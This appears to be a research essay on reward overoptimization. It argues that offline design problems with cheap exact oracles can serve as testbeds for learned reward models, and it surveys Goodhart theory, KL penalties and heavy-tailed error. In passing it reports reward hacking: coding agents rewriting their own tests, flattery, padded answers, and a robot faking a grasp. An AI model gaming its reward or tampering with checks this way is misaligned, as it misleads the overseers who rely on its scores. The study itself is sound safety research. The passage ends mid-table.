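# Offline design problems as cheap testbeds for research on reward overoptimization

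## Offline design, learned reward models and overoptimization

An offline design problem, also called offline model-based optimization, is the task of finding a high-scoring design using only a fixed set of past measurements. The design may be a protein sequence, the formula of a superconductor or the body plan of a robot. The usual method is to fit a model to the measurements and then search for the design that the model scores highest, but that design is often poor. Developers of language models have much the same problem when they train a chatbot against a model of human preferences. They call it overoptimization. Past some point, further optimization raises the score but lowers the quality that the score was meant to track.

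For both fields, we use "true objective" to mean the quantity we want to be high, whether or not anyone can measure it, and "proxy" to mean whatever the optimizer maximizes instead.

### The design problem step by step

The problem starts from a dataset of designs $x_i$, each with a measured score $y_i$. The standard recipe appears in a review of the field by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*. One trains a neural network $\hat f$ to predict the score from the design, choosing the network's parameters to minimize the average squared gap between prediction and measurement. This network is the surrogate, meaning a proxy that researchers fit to past measurements of designs. Then one freezes the network and changes the design instead. Gradient ascent works out which small change would raise the predicted score fastest, makes it, and repeats:

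$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x \hat f(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. After a preset number of steps the search stops, and the last design is the candidate. (Gradient ascent is only the commonest choice. Evolutionary algorithms will do, and some researchers train a generative model to produce designs directly from a desired score.)

Researchers check the candidate against the true objective only at this stage. In a real project, that means synthesizing the protein or building the robot. People who compare search methods can rarely afford this, so a benchmark supplies an oracle, the function it uses as the true objective when scoring final designs. The oracle may be an exact function, a simulator or another learned model, and *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) includes some of each. An offline design problem with an oracle becomes a design testbed when researchers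 use it to study overoptimization. In some testbeds, the oracle is a test landscape, a synthetic function that assigns every possible design a known score.

Offline design allows no new measurements, so nothing corrects the surrogate before the final check. In the online version of the problem, a laboratory measures promising designs during the search and refits the surrogate each time. If the surrogate's prediction for an unfamiliar design is too high, the next experiment exposes the error, so small overestimates do no lasting harm. Kim and colleagues describe the offline version as active learning with zero rounds.

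### Why the search lands on overrated designs

Any surrogate overrates some designs and underrates others. The measurements keep these errors small near the data but don't constrain them far from it. A search for the highest predicted score tends to select overrated designs and pass over underrated ones, because the overrated designs have higher predictions. So even if the errors average out to zero over all designs, the surrogate probably overestimates the winning design, and the overestimate tends to grow as the search widens.

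The geometry of real design spaces makes overoptimization worse. Most strings of amino acids are not working proteins, and most settings of sixty robot parameters do not produce a robot that walks. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) points out that valid designs often form a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space, and that overestimates pull the search off the sheet, towards designs that are invalid as well as low in value. Five years of new methods have not removed the problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still identifies the key difficulty as the risk that the search ends up where the learned model is unreliable.

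Experiments on GB1, a small bacterial protein domain that binds to antibodies, illustrate this. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* describes networks trained on variants close to the natural sequence and used to design five new proteins at increasing distances from it. Only the nearest design was soluble. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) tested thousands of GB1 designs from several network architectures. The architectures inferred markedly different landscapes from the same data, which suggests that, far from the data, a predicted score depends as much on the choice of network as on the protein. Simpler networks did best near the data, while convolutional networks could design proteins far from it that still had the general property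 of folding but had lost the specific function the experimenters wanted.

Offline design methods can't simply stay close to the data, because they aim to beat the best design in it, and Trabucco and colleagues observe in their benchmark paper that the best designs typically lie on the tail of the data distribution. They also explain how a method can hope to find such designs without new measurements. Suppose the objective is $f(x, y) = -x^2 - y^2$, which has its maximum of 0 at (0, 0), and the data contain designs at (0, 2) and (2, 0), each scoring −4. If a surrogate captures the separate contributions of $x$ and $y$, the search can combine $x = 0$ from the first design with $y = 0$ from the second and score far higher than any design in the data. Something similar can work for proteins, since a property such as fluorescence breaks down in part into contributions from neighbouring amino acids.

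So the same move away from the data produces both real improvements and overrated designs, and the surrogate's score does not distinguish them. One family of compromises, called pessimism or conservatism, lowers the proxy's score where the data give it little support. The conservative objective models of Trabucco and colleagues do this during training, by running gradient ascent on the partly trained surrogate and penalizing high predictions at the designs it reaches. The penalty's weight is hard to set, because the overestimates survive if it is too small and no design outside the dataset looks worth trying if it is too large.

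### Training a language model against a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into usable assistants, has a similar structure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the pipeline in statistical terms. Developers begin with a language model fine-tuned on good human-written answers. They show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then use these comparisons to train a learned reward model, a proxy that learns from human (or simulated) judgements and scores the outputs of a language model or agent.

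The standard way to fit a reward model assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the responses' scores. A response that scores one point higher than another is therefore preferred 73% of the time. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no absolute zero. A laboratory assay, by contrast, measures each design separately.

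In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring responses more often. What changes is the policy, the distribution over outputs from which a model or agent samples. Liu and colleagues call the reward model at this stage a "surrogate objective", which is almost the design researchers' own term. The other parts line up too:

| Offline design problem | Training against a learned reward model |
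|---|---|
| Past designs | Pairs of responses to prompts |
| Measured scores | Human preferences between the pairs |
| Surrogate | Learned reward model |
| Candidate design | Response |
| Search over designs | Policy training, or picking the best of several responses |
| Limit on distance from the data | Penalty on distance from the starting policy |
| Check by laboratory or oracle | Check by human raters or a gold reward model |

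A gold reward model replaces human judgement in an experiment, providing both the labels and the final score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much.

The strongest reason to take the table seriously is that the two settings share a failure mechanism as well as matching parts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model's error as dependent on the optimizer's decisions, because training shifts the distribution of responses and that shift determines where the reward model has to extrapolate. The same description fits the GB1 proteins, with designs in place of responses. Beckham's *reflecting on past work*, which looks back on doctoral research in offline design, likens querying the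 true objective to asking a human rater for a verdict.

Offline design differs from policy training against a learned reward model in at least two ways. A design search returns one candidate or a short list, whereas policy training changes the answers to every prompt at once. Developers training a policy can also collect new comparisons partway through and fit a new reward model, as Gao and colleagues recommend, which makes the problem something between offline and online.

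### How far the optimizer has gone

Overoptimization concerns what happens as optimization increases, so studying it requires a measure of how much optimization has been applied. The simplest optimizer is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. It involves no training, and raising n applies more optimization pressure.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an optimized policy has moved from the policy it started as. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. An unchanged policy scores zero. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The measure is useful for comparing policies optimized by the same method, but it is misleading across methods, since Gao and colleagues found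 that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

Developers also use KL divergence to limit overoptimization. They train the model to maximize the average reward minus a weight times the divergence, which is the language-model counterpart of staying close to the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect of the weight with three outputs whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third output, and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output therefore gets a slightly higher reward than the best one.

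Suppose that the starting policy produces the third output 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales, so the averages are easy to work out:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
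| No optimization | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 2.06 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | 4.58 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light optimization works as intended, because it mostly moves probability from the mediocre second output to the good first one. With further optimization, the rare third output becomes dominant. Acceptability falls by more than half over the last 0.03 gain in proxy score, and the proxy column shows no sign of the drop. Checking ordinary outputs beforehand would not have helped much either, because reward and acceptability are positively correlated under the starting policy.

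### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four distinct mechanisms behind it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the true objective plus random error, choosing the highest proxy score partly selects for lucky error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, an answer that scores 2 on the proxy has a true quality of 1 on average. This affects every inexact proxy, but it is fairly harmless in this model because a higher proxy score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise cannot by itself make true quality fall as the proxy rises, so any such fall must involve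 another mechanism.

They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes into a region where the relationship between proxy and objective no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better among the responses people compared, the reward model learns to favor length, and training then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. The overrated proteins are another example.

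Causal Goodhart can involve the same feature, answer length, but a different mistake. Long answers may have been better only because informative answers tend to be long. If so, padding an answer adds length without information and doesn't improve it, even at ordinary lengths, where length and quality really were correlated in the data.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the stock example, which may be a legend, the authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues did not expect it in their experiments because they judged their models too weak for adversarial strategies. Gradient ascent on a protein surrogate has no goals, so an ordinary design testbed does not cover adversarial Goodhart either.

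### Reward hacking as a shared name

Reward hacking, a broader term than overoptimization, means scoring well on a reward in ways its designers did not want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply it to cases ranging from flattery and padded answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them. They treat human ratings, ratings by other AI models and automatic checkers as imperfect proxies for what developers want. Overoptimization refers only to the range where true quality falls as the proxy score rises. An agent that rewrites its tests is reward hacking even if no one has measured how its true quality changes with its proxy score.

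Design researchers and chemists also use the term "reward hacking". In the abstract of their review, Kim and colleagues call the central failure of their field "objective hacking (reward hacking)". *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* links the failure to inputs far from the training data, and *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* gives "predictor hacking" as a synonym. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes an example in which a generator is rewarded for a molecule's docking score, a computed estimate of how well the molecule fits its target protein. The generator may attach long, flexible chains, which inflate the score by touching more of the protein but make the molecule harder to synthesize and worse at crossing membranes.

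A molecule with an inflated docking score resembles a padded answer with an inflated reward, but the resemblance doesn't show that the two have the same cause. Docking programs commonly score contacts with a hand-built formula, so the fault may lie in what the formula leaves out, and more data near the winning molecule would not necessarily fix it. A surrogate that extrapolates badly has a different fault and may need a different remedy.

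Kim and colleagues end their review by proposing that future research apply conservative methods from offline design to the reward models used to train language models. They list controlling superintelligent systems as one possible use. The proposal depends on whether results found in a testbed also hold for learned reward models in use.

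## The argument for studying overoptimization on design problems

Kim and colleagues want to carry remedies from design over to language models. A more ambitious plan would use design problems as the laboratory. Researchers would let a search exploit a surrogate in a problem where the truth is free, find out which remedies help, and apply the lesson to learned reward models. Nobody seems to have published this plan as a whole, but its parts exist in separate literatures. Put together, they make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

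1. Human judgement costs too much for anyone to measure overoptimization finely with it.
2. In some design problems, the true objective costs almost nothing to compute.
3. The same process makes optimization fail in both settings.
4. So results about remedies in design problems also hold for learned reward models.

Gao and colleagues make the point about cost, and people who build benchmarks for protein design provide objectives that take little compute to evaluate. Researchers in both fields have evidence for a shared process. Kim and colleagues assume such a process exists when they recommend conservative design methods for language models.

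### The cost of human judgement

Gao and colleagues argue that human labels are poorly suited to studying overoptimization because estimating how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's takes many labels, the differences are small, and a curve needs measurements at many points. Estimating a preference rate to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 independent comparisons. A curve with 20 points would take about 192,000, and repeating it for ten reward models would take nearly two million.

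A gold reward model or a language model acting as judge also makes labels cheap, but it is itself a learned model. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real human labels because reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, for example, comparing their scores won't reveal the error. An exact design objective doesn't share such errors with the surrogate, which is the best reason to use one even when cheap artificial judges are available.

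Gao and colleagues asked other researchers to check their results in other environments, because the results are valuable to the extent that they reflect something general. They had seen similar-looking curves in a second setting, where a language model answers questions using a web browser. If the same pattern also appeared in the design of proteins or robots, which they did not suggest testing, it would be much harder to attribute to a quirk of language models.

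Human labels can differ from what people want, and better measurement does not address this gap. In a well-known experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves this gap out. Design testbeds leave it out too, because they treat the oracle's score as what the designer wants.

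### Design problems with a nearly free answer

In *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024) define Ehrlich functions, a family of test landscapes for protein-like sequences. A computer can evaluate these functions almost instantly. To tune one search algorithm, they tried 512 settings and used over 200 billion evaluations. The best possible score is also known in advance, so they can tell how far short of it a search has fallen.

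The oracle in a testbed has to stay accurate wherever the search goes, as well as being cheap to run. *AdaLead* (2020), which introduces a search algorithm for biological sequences, makes this a condition for choosing test problems: the quality of the simulated truth should remain consistent as the search moves away from its starting sequence. This condition is essential for research on overoptimization because, if the oracle gets worse with distance, researchers can't tell whether a falling score reflects a bad design or a bad oracle.

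When an oracle can score every design, researchers can run experiments that would be infeasible with human raters. A developer who can't see the true objective has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, and wants to know which ones to trust. Beckham tested five of them by training many versions of a generative model on each of four design datasets, computing all five signs for every version, and checking which sign best tracked the final score. Three of the datasets had a simulator as oracle, and the fourth had a learned stand-in. The sign that did best most often was "agreement", which is measured by asking the generator for a design with a particular score, then checking whether a separately trained model predicts that score for the result. Beckham admits that the correlations come from the same data used to pick the best sign, so they probably overstate how well it works.

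Easy access to the simulator also tempts researchers to cheat, perhaps without noticing. Beckham complains that they keep querying it while they train and tune their methods, which the offline problem forbids. Someone designing a real protein can't do this because it would take too much time and money. A remedy that needs the true objective to set its penalty weight is useless to anyone without access to that objective. Stanton and colleagues partly address this by generating their functions randomly, so researchers can tune on one set and test on another. That stops a method from memorizing a particular landscape, but the method can still become specialized to the whole family of functions.

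A more serious objection is that research on language models and agents now has cheap exact answers of its own:

- *Countdown-Code* (2026) sets a model an arithmetic puzzle to solve in code and lets it edit the file that tests the solution. The proxy pays out if the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the arithmetic is right.
- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to plant exploits in any environment so that a program can detect their use, and applies it to a suite of text-based tasks.
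- *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a remedy in small grid worlds and simulated robots. In one grid world the agent is supposed to push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom pays a spurious 5 points whenever the agent presses it. The experimenters compare their agent with one trained on the true reward.

In all three of these, the flaw is in the environment before optimization starts, and the experimenters know where it is, though *Countdown-Code* at least copies its flaw from real coding pipelines. A learned reward model has flaws that nobody put there, which arise when a network fits limited data and which the optimizer then finds. A design surrogate has the same kind of flaws, and researchers can measure them against an exact answer. Design problems are therefore more useful for studying fitting errors, while *Countdown-Code* is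 clearly the better tool for studying agents that tamper with their tests.

### Whether the same process causes both failures

The argument depends mostly on this premise, which requires design problems to be what some alignment researchers call structural proxies. A structural proxy is a problem that already occurs naturally in present systems and comes from the same dynamics as some future problem, even if the two look quite different. Images altered to fool a classifier are an example, if one thinks they reveal a general gap between what people wanted a network to learn and what it learned. Studying structural proxies differs from most work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave and whose resemblance to real cases is hard to judge. An overrated protein is a naturally occurring problem, since nobody planted the error, but evidence is still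 needed that it comes from the same dynamics as a future problem.

Stanton and colleagues argue that a test function "need not correlate at all" with the application as long as the two share a geometry. Their example is the Ackley function, a bumpy mathematical surface that people have long used to test optimizers. Its value doesn't matter in itself, but the function is useful because real problems also have many local minima and changing curvature. By the same reasoning, we could learn something about chatbots from a protein landscape even though proteins and chatbot answers are unrelated in meaning.

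The reasoning is sound for the purpose Stanton and colleagues had in mind, which was comparing search algorithms. Such an algorithm sees only the shape of the function it searches, so only the shape can matter. Overoptimization involves two functions, the true objective $f$ and the surrogate $\hat f$, and depends on the error between them, $e = \hat f - f$. Along the path of a search, the true score changes at the rate

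$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{d\hat f}{dt} - \frac{de}{dt}$$

so the true score falls while the predicted score rises exactly when the error grows faster than the predicted score does. How fast the error grows depends on where the data lie, how noisy the labels are and what kind of network fits them, as well as on the true objective. A test landscape could reproduce the ruggedness of a real objective perfectly and still give the surrogate the wrong kind of error. For this purpose, the geometry that the two settings must share is the geometry of the error.

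There is some evidence that they share it, at least roughly. On the design side, *Beyond the training set* (2023) describes a classifier trained to tell designs produced by a search from designs in the training data. The more confidently the classifier separates the two, the further the search has moved from the training data. The size of this shift varied with the number of optimization steps. The method is meant to help users keep a search where the surrogate's predictions are reliable.

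*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization in language models to the same kind of distribution shift. Its method repeatedly corrects the reward model to be more accurate on the current policy's outputs, without new labels. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, it beat standard training, which stagnated at a lower reward. Improving the outcome by acting on the suspected cause is better evidence than a correlation between distance and failure, though it doesn't show that distribution shift is the only cause.

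*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) analyses training on a fixed set of human preferences and finds two potentially harmful shifts, one between the trained model and the data and another between the starting model and the data. The paper notes that reward hacking can occur even when the model has moved only a little, and the second shift is one way this can happen. Suppose the starting model favours an excellent answer that hardly appears in the preference data. If 70% of people would prefer that answer to its rival and the data contain a single comparison between them, there is a 30% chance that the answer loses. Even with three comparisons, the majority favours the rival 22% of the time. When the answer loses, training pushes the model away from something it was already doing well.

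Design datasets can also have thin coverage and noisy labels, so part of this failure can occur in design problems too. But the standard design method doesn't begin with a good policy that optimization could make worse. A testbed would have to add one, for instance by starting from a generative model that already produces decent proteins.

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis treats reward hacking as an inevitable result of optimizing under an information bottleneck, since a proxy compresses a rich objective into a much simpler signal. If the hypothesis is true, surrogates and reward models are two cases of one law. But the law is so broad that it predicts failure in both settings without specifying when failure begins in either, or whether the same remedy would delay it in both. The evidence for a shared process is good where the proxy fails by extrapolating from limited data,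 but thin for other kinds of failure.

### What a result about a remedy would show

Reward models and surrogates are both uncertain, which is a plausible reason to try remedies developed for design problems on reward models, as Kim and colleagues suggest. How much a trial on a design problem would add depends on its result.

When nobody can check directly whether an AI system is safe, one proposal from AI safety is to test the available safety methods on a similar problem whose answer the graders know and the methods don't. Aerospace engineers do something like this when they test rocket parts in pressure chambers before a launch. The test problem should be hard to game, and a set of test problems should vary in every respect that is irrelevant to the analogy. For design, this means researchers should test a remedy for overoptimization on robots and materials as well as proteins, so that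 its success can't depend on something peculiar to amino acids.

Suppose someone claims that a certain penalty prevents overoptimization whenever a proxy is fitted to finite data. A single design problem in which the penalty fails refutes the claim, whether or not findings about protein design transfer to chatbots. A simple problem also makes it easier to attribute the failure to the penalty, because there are fewer other possible causes. *Sail into the Headwind* contains a refutation of this kind. It proves that several mainstream methods of preference training remain open to reward hacking, and that keeping the model close to its starting point does not provide enough pessimism to prevent it.

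But a failure on a design problem refutes only the claim that the remedy works in general. The remedy might still work for language models. Failure, like success, is informative about language models only to the extent that the same factors decide the outcome in both settings. As a toy example, suppose that 30% of candidate remedies work in each setting. With some probability, the settings share these factors, so a remedy works in both or in neither. Otherwise, the two outcomes are independent.

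| Chance that the settings share what matters | Chance that the remedy works for reward models, after success in the testbed | The same, after failure in the testbed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 3% |
| 50% | 65% | 15% |
| 10% | 37% | 27% |

In the last row, a success on proteins raises the estimate only from 30% to 37%, which is hardly worth the effort. A failure, however, could still refute a claim of full generality.

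However, a remedy's failure on a simplified problem is not fair evidence against it if the simplification removed structure that the remedy needs. Kim and colleagues observe that data from simple mathematical functions often lack the rich patterns found in real molecules, so such data don't test what deep networks are good at. A remedy that relies on a large model's background knowledge may fail on such a function because none of that knowledge applies.

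Successes on design problems need even more careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues report that simple gradient ascent already does very well on two popular benchmark tasks involving DNA sequences that bind to gene-regulating proteins. A remedy for overoptimization can't demonstrate much on tasks where overoptimization isn't a problem. Kim and colleagues also criticize benchmarks for tending to report overall performance without showing whether a gain came from a better surrogate, a better search or luck. Without knowing why a remedy worked on a protein, we can't tell whether the same reason applies to a reward model.

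*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) gives a reason for caution even within a single field. It first trained reasoning models offline with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then continued training them online against a reward model. A parameter called β controls how conservative the offline training is. The models that were trained more conservatively offline later hacked the reward more. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes a model's outputs less varied, which pushes them outside the reward model's training data, where its errors are easy to exploit. But one of the paper's own measurements does not fit this explanation, because the average distance from the reward model's training data was slightly smaller for the most conservative models (about 0.163, against 0.175 for the least conservative). The effect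 may therefore be real, but its cause remains unclear.

A standard design testbed would not have shown this effect, because it ends after one offline search. The conservative method would have scored well on its first stage. Testbeds could add a second stage in which the search continues with a refitted surrogate, and they probably should when they are used to test remedies meant for language models.

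### Whether a benchmark would crowd out understanding

Some researchers would object to this approach because a convenient score encourages people to pursue the score for its own sake. The best exchange on this concerns a neighbouring field. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes judging tools for detecting hidden misbehaviour in AI systems by how much they improve an automated auditor's success rate on standard test cases. Marks argues that without a measure like this, newcomers don't know what to work on and a few prominent people end up deciding what counts as progress.

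Richard Ngo, commenting on the proposal, disagreed strongly. He argued that the larger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. If physicists after Galileo had settled on a number to improve, he said, they would have lost most of what followed, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. Ngo wants junior researchers to see their job as understanding misalignment, and he thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

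Marks agreed about bad metrics but denied that measurement and insight are opposed. A good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a larger explosion than their predecessors would have thought possible. On this view, the argument should be about whether a particular metric is good.

That seems the right question for design testbeds, and the usual metric does badly on it. Design benchmarks mostly rank methods by the true score of their best designs. Beckham blames much of the illicit querying of simulators on pressure to beat the previous record, which is a small-scale example of what Ngo worries about. A high final score is also weak evidence about overoptimization, since a method can get one by searching well with a surrogate that is still badly wrong. It would be more useful to record the predicted and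 true scores at every step and measure how well a theory predicted where they would diverge, because improving that measure requires an explanation of the divergence.

Two other comments on Marks's proposal also apply here with little change. Fabien Roger doubted that small gains matter at this stage, and would rather find cases where existing methods fail completely and then find techniques that obviously fix them. Ryan Greenblatt mainly worried that the test cases would differ too much from the kinds of misalignment that concern him most for progress on them to be very useful. Marks shares some of this concern and warns against techniques that work only on artificially misaligned models. He suggests also testing on faults that arose unintentionally in released models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Artificial cases are also slow to build. Marks estimates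 that one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work and that a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3 months, whereas creating a new Ehrlich function requires only a new random seed. This difference in time is a good reason to try remedies on design problems first, provided that those that work are then tested on real reward models.

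## What theory and small exact models predict

A result from a design testbed can carry over to reward models only if the two kinds of proxy make similar errors. Mathematical models of Goodhart's law help identify which features of the error matter, because we can change one feature at a time and work out how that affects the result of optimization. Below, $V$ is the true value of an output (a design or a response) drawn from the starting policy, $X$ is the proxy's error on that output, and $U = V + X$ is the proxy score.

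### Noise that is independent of the truth

In the simplest model, $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow normal distributions. The expected true value of an output with proxy score $u$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\,(u - \mathbb{E}[U])$$

Gao and colleagues prove this formula. They also show that it holds approximately for noise with any distribution confined to a narrow range, as long as the true values are still normally distributed.

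With equal variances, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, half of any gain in proxy score is, on average, a gain in true value. If both variances are 1 and both averages are 0, best-of-10 selects an output with an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. Best-of-1,000 raises these to 4.58 and 2.29.

Normal noise can't make the true objective fall, however the true values are distributed. If two outputs have true values of 1 and 0 and the noise has variance 1, the better output is $e^{u - 1/2}$ times as likely as the worse one to receive a score of $u$, which is 4.5 times at a score of 2 and 12 times at a score of 3. For any pair of outputs with different true values, a higher score shifts the odds towards the better one.

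Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, describe a "benign" case in which the correlation between proxy and truth among the top-scoring outputs goes to zero while their average true value keeps growing. These outputs have nearly equal proxy scores, so the scores are little help in predicting which output has the higher true value. A testbed should track the average true value of the selected designs, since a falling correlation among the top-scoring ones is not evidence of harm.

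Majka and El-Mhamdi also let the error depend on the truth, while keeping the two jointly normal. The expected truth then changes by $(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)$ for each point of proxy score, where $a$ is the variance of the truth, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. This slope is positive whenever the truth varies more than the error, but can be negative otherwise. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra proxy point lowers the expected truth by a quarter of a point. Because the relationship is linear, optimization either helps throughout or harms throughout, so no jointly normal model can produce the rise and later fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

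### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the draws that land more than 4 standard deviations above the mean also land more than 5 above it. If the probability of exceeding $x$ is instead $1/x^3$, about half of the draws above 4 are also above 5. Extreme errors are therefore much easier to find when the error distribution has a heavy tail.

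When true value and error are both normally distributed, an output with a very high score usually has a fairly high true value and a fairly lucky error. With heavy tails, one of the two usually accounts for almost the whole score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold for keeping outputs eventually returns their average true value to what it would be with no selection. The proof assumes that true value and error are independent, that the true value has a finite mean, that the error meets a slightly stricter definition of heavy-tailed, and that the true value's tail is lighter by a large enough margin.

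A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post behind the paper, pointed out that "catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up back at the start. Error that is independent of the true score can't push the average true score below its starting value under any method that favours outputs more the higher their surrogate score. A better output is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, because both draw their errors from the same distribution. So if best-of-n lowers the average true score in a testbed below the starting policy's average, the surrogate's errors must depend on the true score.

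Even a nearly perfect proxy can lose all its gains this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add independent error with a power-law tail. In one example, the proxy's correlation with the true value is above 0.9999 before selection, yet as selection becomes stricter, the average true value rises and then drops sharply to the level of an unselected output. They estimate that, with this kind of error, a proxy needs a correlation of about 0.99995 to safely select the top 1%, which is roughly as selective as best-of-100.

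### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail to keep the policy away from extreme errors. If the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

To see how, suppose that an output scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and change the policy so that this happens with probability $1/t$. The average score rises by about 1.5 points however large $t$ is, because the rare outputs score about $1.5t$ each. If the original probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, which is not a heavy tail, the same change adds about 1 point. The costs are very different:

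| Threshold $t$ | KL divergence, tail of $1/t^3$ | KL divergence, tail of $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain its 1.5 points with almost no penalty by slightly raising the probability of a very rare output. This changes only one output in $t$, so if the true score has a light tail, its average barely moves. No penalty weight is large enough to rule this out.

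The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during ordinary penalized training, which might still improve the true value. They also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's expected true value grow without limit.

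Evidence on which case applies to real reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. Because a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, they conclude that heavy-tailed error is probably not the problem in current reward models but might be in later ones.

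Light-tailed, independent error shouldn't cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones that Kwa and colleagues tested. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that the errors depended on the true reward.

### Error that depends on the truth

Independence was the least plausible assumption. Another commenter on the blog post observed that people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and that it fails because it behaves differently in other situations. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with many more artificial faces than real ones. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors are probably not independent, and give an example of how much this can matter.

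Suppose the true values are normal with variance 1, and the proxy score is the true value plus an error. If every output had independent normal error with variance 4, the outputs scoring at least 4 would have an average true value of 0.98, and a higher threshold would raise that average. If the error is removed from every output whose true value is above 1 or below −1, the proxy becomes exact for about a third of outputs and is still unbiased at every true value. But the average true value of the selected outputs then peaks at about 0.74, when the threshold is near 1, and falls to 0.32 at a threshold of 4.

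Making the proxy more accurate made the result worse. Before the change, good outputs could have lucky errors too, and these carried them to the top of the ranking. Afterwards only mediocre outputs could be lucky. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit under extreme selection as 0. It is actually 1, because among the mediocre outputs a higher true value still makes a very high score more likely. Their conclusion survives, since the truth no longer grows without limit.)

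The outcome is worse when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a thicker tail for worse outputs. Optimizing this proxy makes the expected true value infinitely bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when large errors tend to occur on outputs with low true value, optimization drives the true value to its minimum. In their model, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, the opposite of what happens with independent error. Measuring the error's tail without measuring how the error depends on the true value could therefore lead to the wrong prediction.

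| Truth | Error | Average truth under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
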